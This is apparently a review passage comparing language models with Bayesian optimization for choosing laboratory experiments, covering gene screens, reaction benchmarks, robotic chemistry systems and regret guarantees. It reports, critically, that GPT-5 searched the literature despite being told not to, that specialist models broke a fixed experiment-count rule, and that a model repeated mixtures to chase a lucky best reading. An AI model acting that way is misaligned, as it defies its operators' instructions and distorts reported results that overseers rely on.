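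*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) applied this test to genetic screens, in which researchers suppress genes one at a time to see which ones affect a trait, such as how much of an immune signal a cell makes. A gene with a strong effect is a hit. The study used five sets of stored results, each covering more than 18,000 genes. BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing language-model agent, chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table shows the total hits across all five sets, averaged over five runs.

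| Method | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 152 | Not applicable |
| Agent with Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |
| Agent with Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Linear model with gene features | 421 | Not tested |

All three agents did slightly better with false results than with true ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still found about 75% more hits than random choice, so its prior knowledge was useful. Most of that advantage came from two of the five sets, both about immune signals that biologists have studied heavily. On one of the other sets, it did no better than random.

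The true results did contain something to learn. The linear model in the last row predicts each gene's effect from a list of numerical features and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much like the upper confidence bound in Section 4. Those features gave it an advantage over the agents in the table. But Gupta and colleagues also ran it with only Llama's internal representation of each gene, and it found 226 hits to the Llama agent's 183, so the same knowledge produced more hits when a simple statistical method handled the feedback.

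Their claim that classical methods consistently beat the agents is too strong. A Gaussian process with the same gene features found 241 hits, fewer than the Claude agent. More than half of those 241 hits came from one of the five sets, and on the other four the Gaussian process did no better than random choice. The three models in the shuffled test are also old or small by current standards. Qwen has 7 billion parameters, Llama has 8 billion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024.

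### What newer models do with feedback

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a larger collection of screens. They say earlier studies disagreed on whether language models adapt to experimental feedback. The 20 screens cover most of the human genome, and each method chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds. They scored each method by its enrichment factor, the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random choice.

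They also tested the models by withholding the results instead of shuffling them. This is a gentler test, because false results can mislead a model, while missing results leave it with its prior knowledge. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 4.71 with the results and 4.38 without them. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 4.00 with them and 3.65 without. Both models therefore made some use of feedback, but seeing the results of up to 900 earlier experiments raised their scores by only 8% and 10%.

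Even without seeing any results, Gemini did much better than two methods that fit a statistical model to each new screen, which scored 2.59 and 2.41. On this task, a good first guess about which genes matter helped more than learning from scratch. Gemini may have partly recalled that guess from its training data. Edwards and colleagues kept the test screens, which date from after 2021, out of the training data for their own program, but a model released in 2026 may have trained on the papers that reported them.

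That program, AssayFormer, is a narrow one that learned from 1,349 earlier screens how to use the results for some genes to choose the next ones. By itself it scored 4.83, about the same as the best language models. Gemini found hits quickly and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started slowly and kept improving. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose to 5.67. This gain is further evidence that Gemini could have made better use of the accumulated results.

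### Twenty experiments on published reactions

Genetic screens may suit language models unusually well because gene names appear in thousands of papers. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimization on six published sets of chemical reaction data. Each set covers every combination of its options, so a program can "run" an experiment by looking up the result. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each set.

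On the five sets with a single objective, the strongest language models generally matched or beat Bayesian optimization. The gap was widest on two of the harder sets, where MacKnight and colleagues report Cliff's delta values above 0.5. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign by one method beats a randomly chosen campaign by the other, minus the chance of the reverse. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means the first method wins three times out of four.

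One of those sets, on a palladium-catalysed reaction called Buchwald–Hartwig amination, shows why the optimizer struggled. It has three bases, four ligands, 16 aryl halides (one of the two starting materials) and 24 additives, which makes 4,608 possible reactions. No method can try all 24 additives in 20 experiments, but a language model can rule some out before anyone has tested them. Three of the six optimizer versions treated each option as a separate label, so a bad result with one additive did not steer them away from similar ones. The other three used calculated molecular features, which helped on one set and made results worse on two others, including this one.

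The models also tried a wider range of options than the optimizer did. MacKnight and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, scaled so that using each of four ligands five times would score 1 and using the same ligand 20 times would score 0. The models still got better results, although more variety usually makes a search miss some of the best ones. This fits the idea that the models were choosing among already plausible options.

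This result does not show that language models are better in general. Random choice nearly always found excellent conditions in the easiest set, so that set cannot separate good methods from poor ones. According to the abstract, Bayesian optimization was better only on problems with more than one objective, but the discussion also reports that it significantly outperformed many of the models on certain sets. Some models wasted experiments by repeating earlier suggestions, which the Bayesian optimizer never did.

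All six sets count the starting materials among the variables, so a program can raise the yield by picking the aryl halide that reacts most easily. A chemist who needs a particular product cannot do this, because changing the starting material changes the product. Prior knowledge of which molecules are reactive therefore helps more in this benchmark than it would in her own experiments.

The reaction data had also been published, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. MacKnight and colleagues reply that the models did well on a set of amide couplings that was probably too recent to be in their training data, which makes memorization of that dataset a poor explanation. But amide coupling is among the most familiar reactions in drug chemistry, and a model could have learned which reagents work from many other papers. That knowledge is useful to a chemist working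 on amides, but it may not carry over to a reaction that few people have studied. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimization for unfamiliar chemistry and for continuous settings such as temperature, although none of their six datasets includes continuous settings.

### A simulated photocatalyst

Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, returned to the ten-ingredient problem of the mobile robotic chemist. They fitted a statistical model to 1,027 real experiments and used its predictions in place of new measurements, which let them repeat each campaign 20 times. The highest possible rate of hydrogen production in this simulation was 28.37 micromoles an hour.

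The study compared Bayesian optimization alone, language models alone, and a hybrid of the two, in campaigns of 150 experiments each. In the hybrid, the language model chose the first 50 mixtures. Bayesian optimization then chose the mixtures, and the language model chose again when progress stalled.

| Method | Experiments per batch | Average best rate | Campaigns that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
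| Bayesian optimization | 10 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 hybrid | 10 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 10 | 21.3 | 1 of 20 |
| o3 hybrid | 10 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 10 | 26.2 | 9 of 20 |
| Bayesian optimization | 1 | 19.1 | 0 of 20 |
| o3 hybrid | 1 | 24.9 | 2 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 1 | 27.0 | 15 of 20 |

Both language models, o3 and GPT-5, are from OpenAI. Every hybrid beat Bayesian optimization alone, and o3 did slightly better still without the optimizer. GPT-5 did worse without it, mainly because a few of its campaigns went badly wrong.

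The gap depends partly on the optimizer's settings. With batches of ten, the optimizer spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, nearly all of which produced almost no hydrogen. When it chose one experiment at a time after 30 initial ones, its average rose from 11.6 to 19.1, and the gap with o3 shrank by almost half. Cissé and colleagues point out that other versions of Bayesian optimization might do even better.

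A poor start does not explain everything, because o3 also did better in a comparison where it and the optimizer began with the same 50 mixtures, spread evenly across the design space. After 150 experiments, o3 averaged 24.6 and the optimizer 12.0, so the difference must come from how they chose the last 100 mixtures. o3 could still draw on prior knowledge because it had the names of the ingredients. Three of them were dyes, and all three turned out to reduce hydrogen production. The language models could conclude from a few bad results that dyes in general were harmful, while the optimizer treated them as three unrelated variables.

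Cissé and colleagues also gave the o3 hybrid deliberately bad advice, including a recommendation to add dyes. After 25 experiments its average rate was 2.0, compared with 10.5 without advice. It then recovered at least partly in 19 of the 20 campaigns, and reached an average of 20.8. A program that ignored its results would have kept adding dyes. The optimizer in the hybrid may have contributed to the recovery, but in the campaign records the language model cited the failed experiments when it dropped the dyes.

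Useful prior research could also hurt performance. The language models sometimes found the Liverpool group's own 2020 paper on this reaction, which reports that dyes and surfactants do not help. This gave them an unfair advantage of unclear size over the optimizer. Average performance was about the same when Cissé and colleagues told GPT-5 not to search the literature, but it searched anyway in half of those campaigns. When they attached the paper, the GPT-5 hybrid's average after 25 experiments rose from 7.5 to 18.5, but its final average fell from 25.1 to 21.8. The paper had described salt as a minor ingredient, but the group had since found that the best mixtures contain it. The hybrid tended to use too little salt, apparently because it relied too much on the paper and too little on the new results.

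In a second simulation, the programs threw a ball at a target in the French game of pétanque by setting seven variables, such as speed, angle and spin. Bayesian optimization averaged 52.6 points out of 100, and o3 alone averaged 99.5. Tiny changes in the settings spoiled a good throw, and smooth statistical models handle such abrupt changes badly. Prior knowledge also helps a lot in this task, because physics textbooks cover the motion of a thrown ball. Neither simulation included measurement noise.

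### Matching dyes at Livermore

A trial at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used real liquids and removed most of the prior knowledge. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, to a total of 250 microlitres each time. An instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match the readings of a target mixture to within the instrument's stated error.

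The language model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could write and run its own code but had no internet access. Its instructions called the four volumes x and the three readings y and did not mention colour or dyes. The optimizer used a Gaussian process for each wavelength and a variant of expected improvement. Each method had one campaign of 48 mixtures for each of three targets.

| Target | Steps to match: optimizer | Steps to match: model | Lowest error: optimizer | Lowest error: model |
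|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The model had no chemistry to recall, so it could have matched the targets this quickly only by learning from the readings. This makes the trial better evidence of learning than any of the reaction benchmarks. The model did bring general knowledge of how to plan experiments. In all three campaigns, it started with equal volumes of the four liquids and then tested each liquid alone, which showed each one's effect. It later fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve that level off, and changed the type when the fit was poor. On the first target, it found a match before running any code.

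The optimizer's first 12 mixtures were random, and they count towards its total. Not counting these 12 or the model's five opening tests, the optimizer needed 9 more steps to reach the first target and 22 to reach the second, while the model needed 5 and 18. This reduces the model's lead from 11 steps to 4 on both targets. The correction is rough because random mixtures also provide information, but it suggests that much of the lead came from better opening tests. A chemist could give an ordinary optimizer the same five opening mixtures.

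On the third target, the optimizer failed by settling on a narrow range of red mixtures. The opening does not explain this, but the optimizer's settings may. Qin and colleagues used the software's default kernel, and the structural-toughness benchmarks in Section 4 showed how much the choice of surrogate model can matter. The language model could change its statistical method mid-campaign. Qin and colleagues reasonably count this as an advantage, because someone has to do that work for a conventional optimizer. A stronger comparison would include a well-tuned optimizer and a short program that fits a curve to each dye's effect, since that is roughly what the language model did.

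The comparison also includes only three single campaigns, and the model would win all three about one time in eight even if the two methods were equally good. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more confident conclusion may require more experiments.

The lowest errors in the table are harder to interpret than the step counts because the score rewarded the best single reading. Once the model had attributed the remaining error to noise, it used the rest of its budget to repeat nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. In one campaign it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. Similarly, if the chemist with the heated tube repeats her best run ten times and her instrument has an error of 2 points, the highest reading will be about 3 points above the true yield on average, though the product is no better. The model's repeats came after its first match, so they did not affect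 the step counts.

A match was only a limited success, because the two methods' final mixtures for the second target had similar readings at the three wavelengths but were visibly different colours.

### Chemists against a model in Liverpool

Cissé and colleagues had named noisy experiments as their next step. In July 2026, the same Liverpool group reported a trial on real equipment, with a less favorable result for the language model. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light, this time with 25 ingredients: 12 inorganic semiconductor powders, four organic photocatalysts made in the laboratory, a platinum salt, three compounds that supply electrons, three surfactants or dispersants, an acid and a base.

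In the final phase, a team of chemists directed one search and the language model directed two. The chemists' catalyst was more active on average than those from the model's searches. All three searches used the same batch of organic photocatalysts, so batch variation cannot explain the difference. Yeow and colleagues also retested the best mixtures from each search. Retesting matters in a noisy experiment because the highest of many readings is usually high partly by luck, as the repeated dye mixtures showed.

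The model had help from a written description of the experiment, instructions on how to handle noise and a set of reference files. As in the simulation, people had chosen the ingredients, so the trial compared how well chemists and the model searched a list but did not test which of them would have written a better list.

The result is surprising because o3 came close to the best possible mixture in the simulated study. Several differences might explain it. A simulation gives the same result every time, while a real mixture depends on accurate dispensing, fresh solutions and a working detector. In the first phase of the Liverpool trial, the gas chromatograph's detector saturated, so it could not distinguish a good catalyst from a better one. The new problem also had more than twice as many ingredients. In the simulated study, the language models beat a Bayesian optimizer that averaged 11.6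 out of 28.37, but they were never compared with chemists, so the study does not show that a model can beat an expert.

The chemists' group had also been publishing on this kind of photocatalyst since at least 2020, and a less experienced team might have done worse. Bayesian optimization did overtake the 50 chemists in the study described in Section 4. The Liverpool trial included only one human search and two by the model, so it cannot show how often chemists would do better. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a language model will do this kind of search as well as a laboratory's own chemists.

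The main argument for using a language model to choose experiments anyway is that it saves people time, for which a laboratory might accept a somewhat worse catalyst. Yeow and colleagues recorded how long the chemists spent reasoning, which a comparison based only on catalyst activity leaves out. In the simulations, GPT-5 took about 75 minutes to work through 150 experiments in batches of ten. The best simulated results came from reconsidering the plan after every experiment, which is much more practical for a machine that runs all night than for a team of chemists.

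But researchers may need to spend some of those hours checking the model's work. Yeow and colleagues logged errors by the model as well as faults in the workflow, and the simulated campaigns show how a model's errors can go unnoticed. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly failed to write its first suggestions in the required format, and the software substituted random mixtures. The campaign continued and finished at 9.25 micromoles an hour, less than half that model's average. In another, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that adding a base was harmful and used much of its budget on mixtures without one. Both campaigns produced a full set of valid measurements, and Cissé and colleagues found the cause of the poor results only when they read the logs.

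## Language models that set up and supervise a narrow optimizer

Language models and Bayesian optimizers have different weaknesses, so one approach is to divide the work between them. A language model turns the chemist's request into a campaign and revises the campaign when something goes wrong, a Bayesian optimizer picks the routine experiments, and separate software checks commands before they reach the equipment. Möller and colleagues presented a system of this kind, La Agente Óptima, in September 2026. They also published much of the conversation between the operator and the model, which shows who made many of the decisions.

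### Who does what in La Agente Óptima

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Coordinating language model | Talks with the operator, interprets results, proposes changes |
| Specialist language model | Writes and tests the program that runs the campaign |
| Campaign program | Requests an experiment, sends it to the equipment, returns the result, repeats |
| BO-MCP, the optimizer service | Fits the surrogate model, picks experiments, stores results |
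| RoBridge, on the flow-chemistry robot | Checks requests before the robot acts on them |

If the chemist with the heated tube used this system, she would type her goal and the permitted ranges. The specialist model would write a program that gets settings from BO-MCP, sends them to the tube and returns the yield. Neither language model needs to take part in an ordinary cycle. A monitor sends the coordinating model short progress reports and alerts, and the model can revise the program or propose an experiment itself.

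Möller and colleagues compared this arrangement with three simpler ones on two test problems, giving each version three runs of 60 experiments. On a six-variable mathematical function with many local peaks, the full system's best result averaged 0.77 out of 1. A single model that wrote the program without a specialist averaged 0.56. A model that used the same optimizer but relayed every suggestion and result itself averaged 0.32, and one that wrote its own optimizer averaged 0.41.

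The second problem used stored results for 1,728 variants of a palladium-catalysed reaction. All three versions with BO-MCP reached a 90% yield in every run, while the model with its own optimizer did so in one run of three. The single model with BO-MCP did about as well as the full system here and cost half as much across both problems. The results therefore support letting an ordinary program run an established optimizer more strongly than they support adding a second language model. The system's main purpose is to replace the human specialist who sets up the optimizer, but none of the versions tested used such a specialist.

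### What RoBridge rejects and what a technician certifies

RoboChem-Flex is the flow-chemistry robot at the University of Amsterdam. The language model can reach it only through RoBridge, a program on the robot's computer. RoBridge tracks which of nine states the robot is in, such as "ready" or "running", and rejects requests that don't fit the current state. It allows only one campaign at a time and rejects new setup requests while a campaign is running or a person is working on the machine.

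RoBridge also checks the experiment. It rejects unknown settings and values outside the equipment's limits. The program must give exactly one chemical an absolute concentration and state the others relative to it. Each rejection comes with an explanation, so the model can correct the request. For example, the operator asked for a light intensity between 0 and 100%, but RoBridge listed only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% as possible, so the model limited its search to those five values.

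Before a campaign, the model fills in a form listing the chemicals, stock solutions and vials. RoBridge rejects the form if a chemical's registry number fails an arithmetic check, if two vials share a position or if a vial is too large for its holder. But it cannot check whether someone has put the right solution in the right place. A technician therefore has to log in at the robot's computer with a name and PIN, correct the vial table until it matches what is in the machine, and confirm it. RoBridge will not start any chemistry until the technician has done this. The model cannot complete the step itself because the confirmation window has no network connection.

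These checks do not cover whether a measurement makes sense. In the first run of the flow-chemistry campaign, the NMR instrument's software rejected an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The campaign program queued a second run with the same fault before the model stopped the campaign and changed the time to 1.6 seconds. The operator then noticed that the request had not specified the fluorine measurement, so the instrument had apparently used its default. The original 1.64 seconds was the right time for fluorine. The model had earlier pointed out that the default might be wrong, but suggested checking it only after the first result.

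### Twenty-three experiments in a flow reactor

The reaction uses light to attach a trifluoromethyl group, one carbon atom with three fluorines, to another molecule. The group comes from a reagent called TFAA. The reaction also needs a light-absorbing catalyst and a compound that activates the TFAA. The program could vary seven things: the choice and amount of catalyst, the choice and amount of activator, the amount of TFAA, the light intensity and the reaction time.

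The model picked six varied experiments first, and the best of them yielded 30.0%. Bayesian optimization chose the next 14 to raise yield and limit resource use, and the best yield rose to 48.5%. The operator then asked to optimize for yield alone. The model carried all 20 results into a new campaign, and the next experiment yielded 58.8%. Two more experiments, for a total of 23, did not improve on that yield.

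Möller and colleagues compared this with a campaign on the same robot and reaction in which a person directed the Bayesian optimization.

| | Language model in charge | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with no yield | 2 | 27 |

The model's campaign used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less overall, even though running the language models cost $109.55, more than the chemistry did. But most of the saving came from stopping after fewer experiments. For the same spending on consumables, the person's campaign was ahead by 5 percentage points.

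The model's best conditions did use reagents more efficiently, which may partly reflect its original goal of saving resources. It also wasted far fewer experiments. It had some help, since the robot's developers had published results for this reaction in April 2026 and the model searched the web before choosing its opening experiments. Each side ran only one campaign, so luck could also explain some of the difference.

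The operator sent 69 messages over five days, or three for each valid experiment. Möller and colleagues describe the operator's role as "high-level oversight and necessary physical interventions", which understates the role. Some messages were routine, but others corrected the NMR settings, changed the objective or decided what to do with doubtful results. In one case, the robot's software rejected a reading of 25.0%, apparently because the NMR peak was too broad. The model listed the options of discarding the result, accepting it or repeating the experiment. The operator chose to repeat it, and the same conditions gave the 48.5% yield.

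### The green score

The operator had asked for "a green metric of your choice", so the model had to define part of its own objective. It used:

green score = 100 × [1 − (c + t + a + p) / 4]

Here c, t and a are the amounts of catalyst, TFAA and activator, each rescaled so that the lowest permitted amount is 0 and the highest is 1. The light term p is the light intensity, as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the reaction time, which is also rescaled from 0 to 1. In the first valid experiment, c and t were 0.5, a was 0.43 and p was 0.16, which gives a score of 60.3.

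The optimizer combined this with the yield, giving yield more weight:

combined score = (yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2

Some of the choices in the green score are questionable. Raising the catalyst from 0.001 to 0.004 equivalents lowers the score as much as raising TFAA from 0.9 to 3.5 equivalents. The score also leaves out the solvent and does not distinguish ruthenium or iridium catalysts from a metal-free one.

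A more serious problem is that the green score measures what goes into an experiment but not how much product comes out. One experiment used the least of everything and scored a perfect 100, but it yielded only 15.2% and used about 5.9 equivalents of TFAA per equivalent of product. The experiment with the 48.5% yield scored 82.5. Even if TFAA accounted for its whole penalty, it used at most 5.6 equivalents per equivalent of product, less than the experiment with the perfect score. Measuring waste per kilogram of product, which Skilton and colleagues calculated (Section 2), would have avoided this problem.

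Including yield in the combined score largely made up for the flaw. The "greenest" experiment had a combined score of 0.22, compared with 0.54 for the one that yielded 48.5%. The final winner, with a yield of 58.8% and a green score of 74.4, had a combined score of 0.62, so it was also the better result by the original objective. But the program found it only after the operator had dropped the green score.

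Möller and colleagues note that the score closely resembles one people had designed for earlier work on the same family of robots, and conclude that the model arrived at it independently. That independence is hard to establish, because a preprint on the earlier work had appeared the month before and the model had web access. Equal weights on rescaled quantities are also an obvious first choice. The model told the operator that its score was not a formal measure of waste or environmental impact.

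### Failed readings recorded as 180°

The second physical campaign used RAISE, a robot that mixes liquids and photographs droplets of them on a surface. The contact angle, where the edge of a droplet meets the surface, is smaller when the liquid spreads more. The operator asked for a contact angle within 1° of 65° from a mixture of water, ethanol and a detergent. The model based its first two mixtures on published measurements, and they gave 71.4° and 72.7°.

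The specialist model had written the program to record any failed experiment as 180°, the largest possible contact angle. The robot rejected the optimizer's suggestion of 60% ethanol because it could not make that mixture from its stock solutions, and the program recorded 180°. The optimizer's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol, although the best mixtures turned out to contain more. After the operator explained the limit, the model restarted the search with a maximum of 50% ethanol. The best angle fell to 68.6°, at 32% ethanol. Two measurements of similar mixtures then failed, and the program recorded 180° for both.

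A false reading this large can outweigh many real ones. Suppose the surrogate model initially predicts 72° for every mixture, and a nearby mixture has a correlation of 0.8 with the failed one. With no other results nearby, the false reading raises the nearby mixture's predicted angle to 158°, although the mixtures really differ by only a few degrees. McMullen entered a false yield of 0% in his simplex search for a similar reason, but a simplex soon discards its worst point, whereas a Gaussian process keeps using a false result until someone removes it.

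| Problem | Who found the cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot could not make 60% ethanol | Operator | Lower the maximum to 50% |
| The camera software could not trace two droplets | Experimentalist, who found that the backlight had shifted | Nobody told the model during the campaign |
| The program recorded failures as 180° | Language model, when it reviewed the results | Remove the false values and retry failed measurements |

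The coordinating model found a mistake in a program that the specialist model had written, but a person found out why the measurements had failed. The paper's abstract is less precise, crediting the system with identifying and correcting "a mid-run measurement failure". Correcting the program was still useful. With the operator's approval, the coordinating model started a third campaign from the 18 valid results, and five more experiments reached 68.1°. There was time for one last measurement, for which the model directly chose the highest permitted amount of ethanol. The result was 67.8°, so the campaign missed its target.

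The model concluded that 65° was probably unreachable with these ingredients and recommended repeating the best mixture before drawing a chemical conclusion. That advice was sensible because the best result was only 1.8° outside the target range, and three measurements of one mixture had varied by 2.2° (73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°). The model did not use those repeats in its analysis. Möller and colleagues say that it "correctly inferred" the limit, but a single measurement at the edge of the permitted range cannot confirm this.

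### When the optimizer checks the language model

In La Agente Óptima, a language model reviews the optimizer's campaign. Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, instead have the language model propose each experiment and a Gaussian process help decide whether to run it. They expect the language model's advantage to be greatest early on, when there are few results, and to shrink as the Gaussian process learns more.

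One of their three methods uses the upper confidence bound from Section 4, which is the predicted result plus a multiple of its uncertainty. The program finds the experiment with the highest score and compares it with the language model's proposal. It rejects the proposal if:

score of the proposal ≤ highest score − ψ

The user chooses the tolerance ψ and gradually reduces it. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the chemist's optimizer selects 100 °C and 5 minutes, with a predicted yield of 52% and a standard deviation of 10 points, for a score of 72. The language model proposes an experiment with a predicted yield of 57% and a standard deviation of 6 points, which scores 69. If ψ is 5, the program runs the proposal because its score is above 67. Later in the campaign, when ψ has fallen to 2, the program would reject a proposal that scored 3 points below the optimizer's choice and run the optimizer's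 choice instead.

Chang and colleagues prove that this rule does limited harm even if the language model gives deliberately bad advice. They measure harm by regret, the total amount by which the experiments fall short of the best possible result. If the tolerances shrink fast enough, regret grows at the same rate as in ordinary Bayesian optimization. For example, if the tolerance ψ were 10 points divided by the square root of the experiment's number, it would average 1.9 points over 100 experiments and 0.6 over 1,000. The guarantee concerns long-run growth, so it is of little use for judging a campaign of 23 experiments.

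It also assumes that the results vary as smoothly as the kernel implies and that measurement errors are well behaved. A false reading of 180° violates the second assumption. If a language model had proposed a promising mixture with 35% ethanol, a surrogate model trained on the false readings might have rejected it. The rule protects a sound statistical model from bad suggestions. The review in La Agente Óptima can catch bad data or a poorly defined search if the language model notices the problem.

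Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose another arrangement, in which both the language model's prior knowledge and the experimental results pass through a surrogate model and a feasibility check. They have not yet reported results.

### What the planner may redraw

The campaign program's loop is fixed while the program runs. In *LLINBO* the loop stays fixed throughout, because the language model's proposals must come from the same design space as the optimizer's. The coordinating model in La Agente Óptima can change the variables, their ranges and the objective between runs, and it acts as a general planner when it does.

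Its clearest change to the variables came in a computer-only search for porous crystals that might separate xenon from krypton. The operator had described each crystal as a combination of a layout, a node and a connecting piece, and the specialist model turned these into three separate variables. Only 420 of the 2,800 resulting combinations could fit together, and half of the first 30 evaluations went to impossible ones. The optimizer was learning to avoid them, but it could not change how the program described the problem. When the operator asked whether to continue, the coordinating model recommended replacing the three variables with a list of valid combinations. The operator agreed, and all of the next 50 evaluations worked. The best score rose only from 0.487 to 0.502, so the main benefit was fewer wasted evaluations.

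In this case and in both physical campaigns, a person approved or requested the main revisions. RoBridge enforced the robot's limits and the technician's certification but did not check whether the operator had approved a new objective. The flow-chemistry program would run real experiments only if a special option was switched on. But the specialist model had written that requirement and the coordinating model could switch the option on, so the safeguard depended on the models following the operator's instructions.

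Language models do not always follow such instructions exactly. Möller and colleagues tried eight models as the specialist, and in seven of the 48 test runs the model broke the rule to use exactly 60 experiments.

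## Whether a choice of experiment can be explained and repeated

When a campaign ends in a surprising result, a chemist may need to find out why the program ran a particular experiment, perhaps to look for a mistake or answer a referee. How well she can do this depends on four properties. Repeatability means that the same data lead to the same choice. Traceability means having a record of what the program and the equipment did. An explanation is a reason that produced the choice, not just one that would justify it. A guarantee is a proven limit on how badly the search can do.

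A method of choosing experiments can be repeatable or explainable without being both. If a chemist picks experiments at random and saves the seed (the number the computer uses to generate its random choices), anyone can reproduce her list exactly, but no result or chemical knowledge explains her choices. A colleague might have a good reason for trying 90 °C and still choose differently if he saw the same data a month later.

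### Recomputing a choice

A simplex move takes a few lines of arithmetic. In Section 2, run 8 replaced run 2, the worst of the three vertices. The other two were at 75 °C and 66.3 °C, which average 70.65 °C, and reflecting run 2's 70 °C through that average gives 71.3 °C. The same calculation for the reaction time gives 21.9 minutes. Run 2 was replaced because it had the lowest yield. That fully explains the move, but the chemist learns nothing about the reaction from it. To make the move repeatable, the record has to contain the values the program used as well as the ones it measured. McMullen's program entered 0% for a run that had yielded about 80%, and someone with only the measured yields would work out the wrong next move.

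Recomputing a Bayesian choice takes a computer and a longer record: every result so far, the kernel and its length scales, the noise setting, the acquisition function, the software version and the seed. The seed matters because the program usually picks its first experiments at random and may also search for the highest score from random starting points. With this record, the program in Section 4 would choose 100 °C and 5 minutes again, because the expected improvement there was 1.00 point, compared with 0.40 at 75 °C and 20 minutes. This is the real reason for the choice, but few chemists would learn much from it, because the expected improvement depends on a standard deviation of 10 points, which depends on how quickly the kernel fades with temperature.

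### One branch of Adam's record

Adam measured the cloudiness of its yeast cultures about 6.6 million times, which produced 26,495 growth curves. King's group linked these measurements to the questions behind them through a tree of research units, such as studies, trials and tests. Sparkes and colleagues counted over 10,000 units. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) gives 9,312, perhaps because it leaves out a later investigation that reused the data. It also follows one branch of the tree through all ten levels.

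| Level | Research unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Investigation into automating science |
| 2 | Investigation into whether Adam can discover something new |
| 3 | Study to find the genes for orphan enzymes |
| 4 | Study of one enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase |
| 5 | Cycle of study of the gene YER152C |
| 6 | Study of the gene YER152C |
| 7 | Cycle 1 |
| 8 | Trial of lysine |
| 9 | Test with lysine added |
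| 10 | Replicate 1, with more than 300 observations |

YER152C is one of the three genes in the lysine example in Section 3. A researcher can start from a single reading and follow the branch upwards to find which chemical Adam had added, which gene the strain lacked and which enzyme the experiment was about. The record is in a formal logical language, so a program can also search it, for example to find every test that used a given strain and growth medium.

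King and colleagues used the record to study a new question, how losing a gene affects growth in general. In a basic mixture of nutrients, 17 of the 20 altered strains grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This result contradicts a common type of computer model, which assumes that normal yeast already grows as fast as it can. The researchers also used readings from the preparation of the yeast. These readings had played no part in Adam's original conclusions, and a human experimenter might not have kept them.

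Adam's choices also have explanations in the strict sense, because the program derived each experiment from a hypothesis by steps that people can read. It tested lysine because lysine was in stock and lay within two reactions of the enzyme on its map. A true account of the program's reasoning can still include a false conclusion about yeast, as it did for the gene BCY1. But the researchers could trace that error to Adam's model, which did not represent control by protein kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins.

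### A guarantee for upper-confidence-bound search

Good records do not prevent a bad search. A simplex can stop on a local peak however carefully someone documents it. For one form of Bayesian optimization, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved a limit on regret, the total shortfall introduced in Section 9. After n experiments, it is:

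Rₙ = Σ [f(x\*) − f(xₜ)], summed from t = 1 to n

Here f(xₜ) is the true yield at the settings of experiment t, and x\* is the best point in the design space. Suppose the highest possible yield in the heated tube is 70%. Ignoring measurement error, the chemist's eight runs in Section 1 fell short of that by 29, 18, 21, 12, 9, 10, 13 and 15 points. Their total regret is 127 points, or about 16 per run. If the program then repeated its best settings, which yield 61%, indefinitely, the average regret per run would approach 9 points.

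A search is called "no-regret" if its average regret falls towards zero. Its best experiment then eventually comes as close to the maximum as you like, since the best of a set cannot be worse than the average. The chemist can't calculate her regret because she doesn't know the maximum, but a proof can still set an upper limit on it.

The proof applies to a version of the upper confidence bound from Section 4. The program runs the experiment with the highest μ + √βₜ σ, where:

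βₜ = 2 log(N t² π² / 6δ)

N is the number of possible experiments, and δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. With 42 experiments and a δ of 10%, the multiple √βₜ starts at 3.6 and reaches 5.0 by the 20th run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every n:

Rₙ ≤ √(C n βₙ γₙ), where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/s²)

The formula measures yields in units of the model's starting standard deviation, and s is the measurement error in the same units. γₙ is the most information that n experiments could provide about the whole surface. It grows slowly when the surface is smooth, because each new result partly repeats what nearby results have shown. Total regret therefore grows more slowly than the number of experiments, and the average regret per experiment falls towards zero.

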